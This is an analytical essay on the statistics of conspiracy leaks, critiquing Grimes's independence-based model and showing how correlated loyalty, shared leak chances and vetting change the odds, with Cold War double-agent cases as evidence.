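# Correlated Loyalty and the Independence Assumption in Estimates of Conspiracy Leaks

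## The claim that large conspiracies leak, and the assumption behind it

People who doubt a conspiracy theory often reply that someone would have talked. If thousands of people know about a plan, each of them could blow the whistle, boast, or misplace a document, and with enough people one of them will. The same reasoning bears on how well a society is protected against a coup. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, observes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along with them. Advanced AI could do that work instead, so an AI-enabled power grab by one person or a small group would leave fewer people able to give the plan away.

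Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, traces the argument back to Machiavelli and also finds it in Karl Popper and in a 2019 survey of research on conspiracy theories. He thinks the evidence for it is weak because nobody can count the conspiracies that were never exposed, but he grants that a larger group has more potential leakers and so, other things being equal, is more likely to be exposed.

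The philosopher Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calls the claim that large conspiracies leak the argument from loose lips and separates several versions of it. Brian Keeley (1999) argued roughly that anyone who knows how many ways a big secret can get out has little reason to believe that one is being kept. A stronger version holds that any big conspiracy would have come out by now. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the statistical version, which calculates how long a secret should last from the number of people keeping it. Ross points out that only the statistical version can deal with a plot that has just begun, such as a coup in preparation. It is also the only version that quantifies how adding or removing one participant changes the risk of a leak.

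### The independent model

An insider is a person who knows enough about a secret plan to expose it. A leak is any disclosure by an insider, deliberate or accidental. Exposure occurs when outsiders who can stop the plan know of it and believe it, which may happen later than the leak or never. N is the number of insiders, q is the chance that a given insider leaks at some time during the life of the plan, and p is the chance that the insider leaks in any one year.

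Take two insiders, A and B. The chance that both stay silent is the chance that A does, multiplied by the chance that B does given that A has. That much is true of any two people. Then comes the independence assumption, that whether one insider leaks says nothing about whether another will. If it is true, the words "given that A has" make no difference and can go. Each factor is 1 − q, and the chance that both stay silent is (1 − q)². A third insider brings another factor of 1 − q, and so on up to N:

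chance that everyone stays silent = (1 − q)^N

The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − q)^N, where (1 − q)^N is the chance that all N insiders stay silent. If some insiders are more reliable than others, the chance that all stay silent is the product of their individual chances of silence, and the same logic applies.

A large group is likely to leak even if each member is very reliable. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of ever leaking. The chance that they all stay silent is about 90% with 10 insiders, 50% with 69, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. This is why people worry about AI letting a plotter make do with 10 people instead of 500, since the chance of silence would rise from less than 1% to about 90%.

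If any leak means exposure, adding one more insider to a group of N raises the probability of exposure by q(1 − q)^N, the marginal risk of that recruit. At q = 1%, the eleventh insider adds about 0.9 percentage points and the hundred-and-first about 0.37. The later recruit is just as likely to leak but adds less risk because the larger group is more likely to be exposed by someone else.

Adding years raises the risk of a leak in the same way as adding people. An insider with a yearly chance p of leaking stays silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^t, so a group of N does so with probability (1 − p)^(N × t). The risk depends only on the product of people and years, so ten people keeping a secret for fifty years run the same risk as five hundred people keeping it for one.

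### Grimes's estimates

Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to show that some popular theories about science cannot be true: that NASA faked the Moon landings, that climate change is a hoax, that health bodies hide the dangers of vaccines, and that drug companies are withholding a cure for cancer. The BBC, *The Washington Post* and *Wired* reported the result, and Hagen complains that the press coverage was almost entirely uncritical.

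The model starts from three assumptions. Conspirators are for the most part dedicated to concealment. Any leak by any one of them is enough to expose the whole affair (a premise that critics dispute). And only leaks from inside count, so that detectives and journalists play no part. From these Grimes concludes that exposure is "a relatively rare and independent event" and treats it as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive at random, without influencing one another, at some average rate. If the average is φ events a year, the chance of none at all in t years is exp(−tφ). For φ he takes 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives the probability L that the conspiracy has failed by year t:

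L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance program PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of worthless forensic evidence. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of failing by the time it was exposed, and solved for p. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as insiders for six years, which gives p = 4.09 × 10^−6, or about one leak per year for every 245,000 insiders. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people over 25 years, gives almost the same value. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gives a value sixty times as high.

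Grimes used the lowest of the three estimates of p to favor the conspirators. He also deliberately overcounted the insiders, which lowers p further. Three exposed scandals may not represent conspiracies in general, which is a weakness of the method, but the choice of p does not affect the logic of the formula.

Grimes used that p to calculate how many people a conspiracy can include if its risk of exposure must stay below 5%. For a conspiracy lasting 5 years, the limit is 2,521 people according to his text and formula, though his table has 2,531. For 10 years the limit is 1,257, for 20 years 628, and for a century 125.

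Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand or more "quickly become untenable". That conclusion depends largely on the 5% rule. With 1,000 people and the same p, his formula puts the probability of exposure below one half for about 170 years. Ross similarly calculates that 100 conspirators would have about a 4% chance of exposure in a century and would take about 7,327 years to reach 95%. A plotter who would accept a one-in-three risk could involve far more people, or plot for far longer, than the limits suggest. On Grimes's own terms, a group as small as AI might allow is very unlikely to be exposed by its own members unless its p is much higher than the PRISM figure.

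Grimes also modeled conspiracies whose membership shrinks, for example because the people behind a single past event grow old and die. His original curves wrongly showed the probability of failure rising for some decades and then falling as the conspirators died. It cannot fall, because a leaked secret stays leaked. A reader on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the curves to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes accepted the point, and within weeks his *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for changing groups with one that adds up the risk year by year. In the corrected text, a single-event conspiracy of about 1,328 people passes a 5% probability of failure within 10 years. The results for groups of constant size, on which his main conclusions rest, did not change.

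### A ceiling of one leak a year

The correction did not fix a separate error in the constant-size formula. Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one of N independent insiders leaks within a year, where the Poisson formula requires a rate, the average number of leaks per year. Ross rebuilds the formula step by step and makes the same substitution without comment.

For small groups, the probability and the average are nearly equal. With 1,000 insiders, they are 0.00408 and 0.00409. The gap widens as the group grows, because only the average can exceed 1. If each of the 411,000 people NASA employed at its peak had Grimes's p, there would be an average of 1.68 leaks a year, but the formula uses the probability, 0.81. For a billion insiders it would use just under 1, which implies a 37% chance that none of them leaks anything for a year. Under the formula, a conspiracy of any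 size takes at least three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

Under true independence, the group stays silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(N × t). For small p, this is approximately exp(−pNt), so the rate should be p × N. The table compares Grimes's published times with the corrected ones.

| Supposed conspiracy | Insiders | Years to 95%, Grimes's formula | Years to 95%, true independence with the same p |
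|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine cover-up, two public health bodies only | 22,000 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| Climate hoax, climate scientists only | 29,083 | 26.8 | 25.2 |
| Faked Moon landing | 411,000 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Suppressed cancer cure | 714,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Grimes (2021) unintentionally tested this fault in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applied the model to claims that the pandemic was a hoax or that 5G radio signals caused the disease. He kept his old estimate of p but converted it into a weekly chance, 7.69 × 10^−8, and counted time in weeks, which moved the ceiling from one leak a year to one leak a week. In this version, a cover-up by ten telecoms companies with about 2.1 million employees reaches a 95% chance of a leak in 20 weeks. The yearly formula of 2016 gives three years for the same people and practically the same p. A sound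 model would give the same answer whether time was counted in weeks or years. The 2021 figures are much nearer to what independence implies (about 18 weeks in this case), because a ceiling of one leak a week barely limits the result.

None of this supports the claim that the Moon landing was faked. The flaw makes huge conspiracies look more durable than they would be if insiders were independent, so correcting it strengthens Grimes's case against them. For a group of a few hundred, the correction changes almost nothing, but whether the insiders are independent does matter.

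### Why insiders may not be independent

Ross has two reasons to think they are not. One concerns a single person over time. Grimes describes his process as memoryless, meaning an insider who has kept the secret for twenty years is exactly as likely to leak next year as one who learned it yesterday. Ross replies that past behavior is the best guide to future behavior, so long silence makes further silence more likely.

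This can happen even if nobody changes. Suppose, for example, that half of all insiders would never leak and each of the others has a 10% chance of leaking each year. An insider picked at random then has a 5% chance of leaking in the first year. If that person stays silent for ten years, the chance that they are in the group that might leak falls from 50% to about 26%, and their chance of leaking in the eleventh year is about 2.6%.

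Ross offers no data here, and the rule surely has exceptions, since an insider may retire, fall out with the others, or want to confess before dying. The rule is also not quite an objection to independence between insiders. Ten people could each become less likely to leak every year, independently of one another, and the model would then need only a falling p. Independence fails when the same thing makes both A and B reliable. A's long silence is then evidence about B, and the words "given that A has" can no longer be dropped.

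Ross's other reason is that insiders can influence each other. A large conspiracy would probably have a hierarchy, and those at the top can threaten those below. As long as the people who make the threats keep the secret, their subordinates are more likely to keep it too.

This is the stronger objection, although a threat does not always invalidate the model. Suppose the leaders frighten everyone equally and the fear never lifts. Each insider's q then falls, say from 1% to 0.1%, and (1 − q)^N still gives the right answer with the new q. This is a level effect, a change in the average insider's chance of leaking. A dependence effect is a change in how far insiders leak or stay silent *together*, with the average chance held fixed. Lowering q accounts for only part of Ross's case, because the fear there depends on what particular people do and so also creates a dependence effect. Everyone keeps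 quiet while the leader is loyal, but if the leader defects, they all lose their reason for silence on the same day.

Ross finds that none of Grimes's three assumptions rules this out. The conspirators' dedication makes leaks rare, but it doesn't affect whether one leak makes another more likely. The other two assumptions, that any leak is enough for exposure and that outsiders play no part, have no bearing on whether leaks are rare or independent.

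An extreme case supports Ross. Suppose a thousand devoted conspirators would confess if and only if their leader did, and the leader has a one-in-a-million chance of confessing. Each member then has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking. Leaks are very rare, everyone is dedicated, and all three of Grimes's assumptions are true. With that value of q and a thousand members, the independent model gives a risk of about one in a thousand. The real risk is one in a million, however many members there are.

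Grimes also defends the model by arguing that Poisson statistics are justified for discrete events, such as cars arriving at a traffic light or radiation damaging DNA, and should hold for the exposure of conspiracies as well. The number of rare events among many candidates does approximately follow a Poisson distribution, provided the candidates are independent or nearly so, but that condition is what is in dispute. Cars on an open road may arrive independently, but cars that have just left the previous traffic light arrive in a bunch because one signal released them all. Whether insiders act independently or together depends on how people behave, and cannot be inferred from the fact that exposures are discrete and rare.

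Ross considers the defense that independence is a useful simplification, of the kind every model needs, and replies that a simplification is justified only if the results stay close to the truth when it doesn't hold, and that Grimes gives no reason to think they would. That seems right, but the estimates may still not be badly off, since the objection doesn't establish how large the error is or whether they are too high or too low.

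Grimes partly concedes the point. When he discusses conspirators who disappear quickly, perhaps because their fellows are killing them, he remarks that this would spread panic and disunity among the rest, and he lets p rise for every survivor as the numbers shrink. In that variant, what happens to some insiders affects how likely the others are to leak. He sets it aside as unrealistic and returns to a constant p. He later acknowledges that his theory "does not consider the dynamics, motivations and interactions of individual agents", and suggests that agent-based models, computer simulations in which many separate actors respond to one another by set rules, might capture the frictions and pressures inside a real conspiracy. His COVID-19 paper did not use such a model. It added a growing number of researchers to the pool of insiders and again treated each one's chance of leaking as independent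 of the rest.

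## What correlation does to the chance that everyone stays silent

If 100 plots have 100 insiders each, and the average insider has a 2% chance of ever leaking, about 200 of the 10,000 insiders will leak, whether or not their decisions are correlated. If they act independently, the leakers will be spread across about 87 plots, and 13 plots will stay secret. If leakers come in groups of about twelve, each within a single plot, they will be found in only 17 plots, and 83 will stay secret. Correlation keeps more plots secret at the same average leak rate because further leaks do no harm to a plot that is already exposed. This assumes that one leak is enough to expose a plot, which may not be true.

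This is purely a dependence effect, since a level effect would change the total of 200. Devotion to a leader, like fear of one, probably has both effects. They change differently with group size, so estimating the risk for a smaller or larger plot requires separating them.

In the running example, q stays at 2% and the correlation ρ between any two insiders is 0.1. Neither number is an estimate of how real plotters behave. A correlation of 0.1 is considerable for rare events, even though it sounds weak. If insider A leaks, the chance that insider B leaks at some point rises from 2% to 11.8%, and if A never leaks, it falls to 1.8%.

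### How far the average alone narrows the answer

An estimator who knows q and N but nothing about the ties between insiders can only put limits on the chance of at least one leak. It can't be lower than q, because A alone leaks with chance q, and it equals q when the insiders either all leak or all stay silent. It can't be higher than the sum of the individual chances, Nq, or higher than 1. If q is 2%, the limits are 2% and 20% for ten insiders, and 2% and 100% for a hundred.

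Negative correlation can make a leak more likely than it would be under independence. Suppose the police always have exactly one informer in every group of 50, and nobody else would ever talk. Each insider has the same 2% chance of talking as before, but a leak is certain, whereas independence would put its probability at 64%. The correlation is negative because learning that A is the informer rules out B. Among N people who are all equally correlated, though, ρ can't go below −1/(N − 1), so in a large group it can be only slightly negative. For a hundred people the minimum is about −0.01, while the maximum is 1.

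### One chance shared by the whole plot

A simple way to produce positive correlation is to give all the insiders in a plot the same chance of leaking, Q, and let Q differ from plot to plot. It might be high where the leader looks likely to lose and low where everyone believes in the cause. Within a plot the insiders decide independently, so they all stay silent with chance (1 − Q)^N. An outsider who doesn't know Q has to average over its possible values:

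chance that everyone stays silent = E[(1 − Q)^N]

Here E stands for the average, and the average of Q itself is q.

When Q varies between plots, the average chance of total silence is never lower than the independent figure, (1 − q)^N. Suppose that each plot has a hundred insiders, and that Q is zero in half of all plots and 4% in the other half. If Q were 2% everywhere, a plot would have a 13% chance of total silence. Lowering Q to zero raises that chance to 100%, a gain of 87 points. Raising Q to 4% lowers it to 2%, a loss of only about 12 points, because it was already close to zero. The average across all plots is 51%. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of several points on a curve that bends upward, such as (1 − Q)^N plotted against Q, is at least the height of the curve at their average. The correlation between two insiders in this example is only 0.02, but it cuts the chance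 of a leak from 87% to 49%.

Engineers ran into the same problem with backup systems. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies computers that run several versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, and go by majority vote. Designers had hoped the versions would fail independently. For each possible input, Eckhardt and Lee considered the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. An input that is hard for everyone makes versions fail together even if the programmers worked separately. The chance that two versions both fail exceeds the product of their separate chances by exactly the variance of that proportion across inputs. They prove that failures are independent only if the proportion is the same for practically every input.

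Each insider in the running example has a 98% chance of staying silent, and the secret survives only if all of them do. For two insiders, the variance of Q raises the chance that both stay silent only from 96.0% to 96.2%, but the difference widens as the group grows. Eckhardt and Lee also point out that selecting software versions independently does not make their failures independent. Similarly, recruiting strangers does not make their decisions to leak independent, because they will all hear the same news about whether the plot is winning.

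A theorem that Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 gives a reason for assuming a shared Q. It applies to exchangeable events, meaning that the probability of any pattern of leaks and silences stays the same if the insiders trade places. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) contains a short proof that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no events is a mixture of independent sequences, as if a Q were drawn at random and each person then decided independently with that probability.

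Because real plots are finite, the theorem holds only approximately for them. According to *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023), the approximation works when the group is a small part of a larger exchangeable one. It would work for ten plotters drawn from thousands of equally eligible officers, but not for the group of 50 with exactly one informer, because a shared Q can't produce negative correlation. Insiders whom an estimator can tell apart, such as a general and a driver, are not exchangeable, and groups that mix loyalists with outsiders need separate treatment.

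Q can also represent the estimator's uncertainty about the leak rate. Even if the insiders in every plot were independent, someone unsure of their leak rate should calculate the chance of a leak at each possible rate and then average those chances. The highest of Grimes's three estimates of p is about sixty times each of the other two. For 1,000 insiders over ten years, averaging the three estimates first implies a 57% chance of a leak, while averaging the chances gives 33%.

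Differences among people *inside* one plot slightly raise the chance of a leak. Suppose that half of all potential insiders would never leak and the other half each have a 4% chance. If every plot of a hundred contains fifty of each kind, acting independently, the chance of a leak is 87.0%, compared with 86.7% for a hundred people at 2% each. The chance is higher because the probability that everyone stays silent is the product of the individual probabilities, and a product of unequal probabilities is always smaller than the product of equal ones with the same average. If the same people sort themselves so that each plot contains only one kind, the average chance of a leak falls to 49%.

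Variation in ability can help a group that decides by majority. *More, better or different?* (2024) recounts a 1956 theorem of Wassily Hoeffding about independent jurors of unequal ability. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority verdict 78% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, their average is still 70% and the majority is always right. This doesn't carry over to keeping a secret, because the insiders who stay silent can't undo another insider's leak.

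### Four models with the same average and the same correlation

The table compares the chance of at least one leak under independence and under three kinds of dependence. The average chance that an insider leaks is 2% in every row, and the correlation between any two insiders is exactly 0.1 in models B, C and D.

| Model | What ties the insiders together | 10 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
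|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing: they are independent | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| B | With probability 0.1 they all share one decision; otherwise they are independent | 17% | 78% | 90% |
| C | They share a Q that follows a beta distribution | 13% | 37% | 58% |
| D | 83% of plots never leak; in the rest, each insider leaks with probability 11.8% | 12% | 17% | 17% |

In Model B, everyone stays silent with probability 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9(1 − q)^N. As the group grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays at 9.8%, so the chance of a leak never goes above about 90%. The idea comes from reliability engineering, where nuclear risk analysts attribute part of each component's failure probability to common causes, such as a design fault, that disable several components at once.

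Model C uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for an unknown proportion between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b. The average of Q is a/(a + b). Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori show in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* that the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). An average of 2% and a correlation of 0.1 require a = 0.18 and b = 8.82. The number of leakers then follows a beta-binomial distribution. Biologists adopted this distribution in the 1970s to study how chemicals harm fetuses, because affected fetuses cluster in litters and the independent model fitted the counts badly. Credit risk analysts also need correlated models because borrowers tend to default together.

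Model D has only two kinds of plot. The 11.8% figure gives a correlation of 0.1, and about 17% of plots must then be leaky to bring the average to 2%. A leaky plot with a hundred insiders is almost certain to leak, so adding nine hundred more makes almost no difference.

For a hundred insiders, the answer ranges from 17% to 78% even though the average and the pairwise correlation are the same. Hisakado and colleagues likewise found what they call "drastically different" profiles for 30 variables, each with a 50% chance of a yes, and a pairwise correlation of 0.3. Their beta-binomial had one broad hump, a mixture of two binomials had two separate peaks, and a model from the rating agency Moody's produced an irregular, rippling curve. Eckhardt and Lee had also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

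The reason is that ρ fixes only how often two given insiders leak together, while the silence of a hundred also depends on how larger groups behave. When the insiders share a Q, a large group's chance of silence depends almost entirely on how often Q is very close to zero. Q is below one in a thousand in about 46% of plots in model C, and exactly zero in 83% of plots in model D.

Correlation protects a large plot when the common cause keeps everyone quiet, but hardly helps when it makes everyone leak at once, as a scandal that turned them all against the leader would. Hisakado and colleagues describe a model of the second kind, called "binomial plus", in which all members occasionally say yes together and otherwise act independently. To match the running example, all the insiders must leak together with a probability of about 0.2% and otherwise leak independently with a probability of 1.8%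 each. The correlation is again 0.1. The chance of a leak is 17% for ten insiders, 84% for a hundred and practically 100% for a thousand, which is hardly better for the plotters than independence.

Evidence can hardly check the choice of a beta distribution. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) identifies two assumptions behind it that nobody can verify: that the group could be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence, and that the unknown chance follows a beta distribution. *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) describes an alternative model that the statistician Kuk proposed in 2004. Applied to leaks, it makes the chance of total silence (1 − q) to the power N^γ, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and a lower value means more correlation. A γ of 0.925 matches the running example. With that value, a hundred insiders have a 76% chance of a leak, against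 37% in model C, and a leak among a thousand is practically certain.

Model C gives odd results when extrapolated far enough. Under independence, a 95% chance of a leak requires 149 insiders, but in model C it requires about 140 million. That figure depends on the shape of the beta curve extremely close to zero, and no plot could be large enough to test it. The model is more useful as a warning about the independent estimate than as a replacement for it.

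An analyst who mistakes correlation between insiders for a lower chance that each one leaks will misjudge plots of other sizes. Suppose that model C is true and that the analyst has good records of many 100-person plots, of which 37% leaked. Assuming independence, the analyst would infer that each insider had a 0.46% chance of leaking, less than a quarter of the true 2%. That rate implies a 4.5% chance of a leak for a ten-person plot, when the true figure is 13%, and a 99% chance for a thousand-person plot, when the true figure is 58%. Grimes took his p from large groups. If real plots are at all like model C, that choice by itself makes small plots look less likely to leak than they are, though his reliance on plots that did come to light has the opposite effect.

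### What one more insider adds

The marginal risk of a recruit can mean either the chance that the recruit leaks given that none of the N existing insiders does, or the rise in the plot's overall chance of exposure. The rise equals that conditional chance multiplied by the chance that all N existing insiders stay silent. If insiders leak independently, each with probability q, the conditional chance is q for any N, and the rise is q(1 − q)^N.

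In model C the conditional chance of a leak is a/(a + b + N). The recursion of Hisakado and colleagues gives the same formula. The chance falls as the group grows, because the silence of many people is evidence that their plot is the kind that doesn't leak.

| Existing insiders | Recruit's leak chance if the others stay silent: A | The same: C | Rise in chance of exposure, in percentage points: A | The same: C |
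|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0.95% | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.17% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.09% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.02% | practically 0 | 0.01 |

With a hundred insiders, a new recruit in model C is about one-twelfth as likely to be the one who breaks the silence as under independence, but adds about 40% as much to the plot's overall risk of a leak. Beyond about 180 insiders, a recruit adds more risk in model C than under independence, because more than half of such plots would still be secret in model C and so could still leak.

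In model D, if a hundred insiders stay silent, the hundred-and-first has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of leaking, because their silence makes it almost certain that the plot is the kind that never leaks. In model B the chance is 1.1%, about half of what it would be if insiders acted independently.

These differences add up when a plot involves far fewer people. Going from a hundred insiders to ten lowers the chance of a leak by 68 percentage points under independence, by 24 in model C and by 5 in model D. If correlation is strong and of the kind that keeps people quiet, losing those ninety insiders reduces the protection of outsiders much less than one would expect from their number.

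The formula for model C also describes a thought experiment called Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back with another of the same color, and draws again. Here the urn would start with a weight of 0.18 for leaking and 8.82 for silence, and each person who keeps quiet would add 1 to the weight for silence. Each silence would make the next more likely, as if insiders took courage from the example of the others. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) shows that the urn and the shared, hidden chance are mathematically the same model. A record of who leaked and who didn't therefore isn't enough to determine whether plotters influenced one another or were alike from the start. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as how the leaders recruited them and what each knew of the others.

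### The effective number of insiders

One way to express how much correlation protects a plot is the effective number of insiders, which is how many independent insiders, with the same q, would have the same chance of total silence. In model C, a hundred insiders have a 63% chance of all staying silent. About 23 independent insiders at 2% each would have the same chance, so the effective number is 23. In the same model, the effective number is 7 for ten insiders and 43 for a thousand. For a hundred insiders, it is 76 in model B and 9 in model D.

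Survey researchers have a well-known formula to account for correlated answers. A pollster who interviews a hundred people in a few villages learns less than one who interviews a hundred people scattered across the country, because neighbors tend to give similar answers. The effective sample size is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is 9.2 for a hundred people and a correlation of 0.1. This is the number of independent people whose average answer would be equally uncertain, so it depends only on the variance. The formula can't be relied on for leaks, because total silence is a single extreme outcome and the variance doesn't determine how likely it is. In models B, C and D, the number of leakers among a hundred has the same standard deviation, 4.6 instead of the 1.4 under independence. The formula happens to give the right chance of a leak for a hundred insiders in model D, but in model B it gives 17%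 when the true figure is 78%.

A similar problem arises in voting theory. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, holds that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, provided that the voters are independent and each is right more often than not. Krishna Ladha extended it to dependent votes in 1992. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that such extensions need a limit on the average correlation, because highly correlated voters will mostly vote the same way and adding more of them achieves little. Such a limit can be enough for majorities, because the result depends on how most people vote. We can infer much less from it about the chance of a leak, because a leak needs only one person.

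*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to people who ask several AI systems the same question. If the systems make similar errors, they will all be wrong more often than if their errors were independent, and the user can't tell from their agreement whether they are right. Similarly, unanimous silence could mean that there is no plot or that everyone involved is keeping quiet.

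Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a hundred-person plot exists and then hears nothing for as long as it would have lasted. If insiders are independent, the silence should lower that estimate to about 1.5%. Silence is weaker evidence against a plot if insiders would leak or stay silent together, so the estimate should fall only to 6.6% in model C and 8.4% in model D. These figures assume that nobody invents a leak about a plot that doesn't exist.

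A shortage of leaks doesn't prove correlation either. Sasahara and colleagues use the independent model as a baseline and call it a "dissent deficit" when there is less disagreement than the model predicts. They warn that easy questions or advisers of unequal accuracy can cause a deficit even when advisers are independent, so an analyst has to adjust for both before attributing the deficit to correlation. For plots, the obvious alternative explanation is a low average q. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs plots of different sizes, or counts of how many insiders leaked in each. At q = 2% and N = 100, a plot that leaks at all has 2.3 leakers on average under independence, 5.4 in model C and 11.8 in model D. In practice such counts are hard to get, because insiders who would have leaked later have no reason to once the story is out.

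### Why older secrets leak less often

When insiders share a Q, the group's leak rate falls over time, as a single insider's does when some people would never leak. Suppose that the 2% covers ten years, that each insider's risk is spread evenly over those years, and that the plot may last longer. Under independence, a plot with a hundred insiders that is still secret has an 18% chance of a first leak each year. In model D, the chance is 12% in the first year, 3.9% in the second and 1.2% in the third, if nobody has leaked before then. With ten insiders, the chance starts at 2% a year in both models. After ten silent years, it is still 2% under independence but has fallen to 0.65% in model D.

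The plots most prone to leaking tend to be exposed first, which leaves the less leaky ones. *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials* (Mi, 1998) similarly explains that the failure rate of a mixed batch falls because the weak parts drop out. This happens faster among larger plots, since more people could leak each year.

When plots are pooled, the overall leak rate can fall over time even if the risk of a leak is rising within each plot, for instance because an aging leader is losing control. An analyst who finds that old secrets leak less often than new ones has learned something about which plots survive, but can't conclude that any one plot is getting safer.

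## How vetting and shared ideology make insiders alike

Plotters recruit friends, relatives and fellow believers, or people who have passed some test of loyalty. Choosing people this way lowers the average insider's chance of leaking. It can also produce the shared chance, Q, that makes insiders leak or stay silent together.

### What a test of loyalty does

Suppose a recruiter has 1,000 candidates. Of these, 900 are steady and would never leak, and the other 100 are doubtful and each have a 20% chance of leaking. The average chance is 2%, as in the running example. The recruiter can't tell the two groups apart and relies on an imperfect signal such as an interview, a reference or a record of service. Steady candidates tend to score higher, and 65% of them pass, compared with 15% of the doubtful ones. The recruiter admits 585 steady people and 15 doubtful ones. Doubtful people make up 2.5%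 of those admitted, and the average chance of leaking drops to 0.5%.

So far, vetting only lowers the leak rate. If the test's errors are independent from one candidate to the next, the formula that assumes independence still works, with 0.5% in place of 2%.

Another test might catch every doubtful candidate in three plots out of four but be useless in the fourth, perhaps because the doubtful candidates there know which answers the recruiter wants. The insiders in that fourth plot are no more reliable than people picked at random. The average chance of leaking is again 0.5%, but the mistakes all fall in the same plots.

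| Chance of at least one leak | 10 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting (2% each) | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Vetting with separate mistakes (0.5% each) | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| Vetting with a shared blind spot (0.5% on average) | 4.6% | 22% | 25% |

With ten insiders, nearly all the benefit of vetting comes from the lower average, but with a thousand, nearly all of it comes from the blind spot, even though the correlation between two insiders is only about 0.015. An estimate for a small plot therefore depends mainly on how good the test is, and whether the test's errors are correlated matters more as the plot gets larger.

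A stricter test still admits the informers it can't detect, and can increase their share of recruits. Suppose 990 candidates are honest and 10 are police informers who always pass because their handlers have coached them. If 65% of the honest candidates pass, informers make up 1.5% of those admitted. If the recruiter makes the test so strict that only 20% of the honest candidates pass, the informers' share rises to 4.8%.

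### Tests that failed for many people at once

Governments have tested far more people for loyalty than plotters have, so governments' failures are easier to study. In 1934 Arnold Deutsch, a Soviet intelligence officer in London, began recruiting Cambridge communists who could expect careers in government. Five of Moscow's Cambridge recruits became notorious: Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. All five joined the Foreign Office or the secret services, and in 1944 Philby took charge of the MI6 section that worked against Soviet espionage.

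British checks in the 1930s consisted mostly of a search for the applicant's name in the files of MI5, the domestic security service, and the word of someone who knew the family. A communist who had stayed off the party's books and now talked like a conservative could pass both. Maclean's interviewers did ask about his communism, and they accepted him even though, by his own later account, he replied that he hadn't entirely shaken it off. He fled with Burgess in May 1951, sixteen years after joining the Foreign Office. Britain didn't begin systematic inquiries into the lives of officials in sensitive posts until the early 1950s. Social class can't fully explain the failure, because Cairncross was a Scottish ironmonger's son who got in by examination. A check that didn't look into student politics was as weak against him as against the other four spies.

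The CIA did worse in Cuba. On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. Anderson and Van Atta, in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*, reported what he told the CIA: nearly every agent it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was working for Fidel Castro. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) counts four dozen double agents over almost three decades, citing a book by a former CIA analyst. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* also gives about four dozen, but over forty years, which can't be right, since Castro took power in 1959.

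Some people doubted the story at first. One former American counterintelligence expert told the Miami Herald that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop". When Cuban television began showing the double agents that July, US officials called the series a campaign to endanger American diplomats and distract Cubans from problems at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim*. But the series presented 27 of them with their CIA radios and cameras, and Anderson and Van Atta's sources in the agency said Aspillaga's names and dates checked out.

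The near-total failure in Cuba doesn't prove that the errors were correlated, because the average chance that a recruit was a double agent may simply have been very high there. Comparing countries gives better evidence. In East Germany, the Washington Free Beacon reports, every agent the CIA had recruited was working for the Stasi, the secret police. But in the Soviet Union the CIA had genuine agents, several of whom Moscow executed after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed them. The failures clustered by country, as they would if each country had its own Q. Vetting was only part of the reason. Some of the Cubans had been loyal to Castro from the start, but Cuban counterintelligence turned others after the CIA recruited them.

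The double agents were also insiders in one of Castro's secrets. Dozens of them, and the officers who ran them, deceived the CIA for more than twenty years. Then a man who had run such agents for about a dozen years left and exposed nearly all of them at once.

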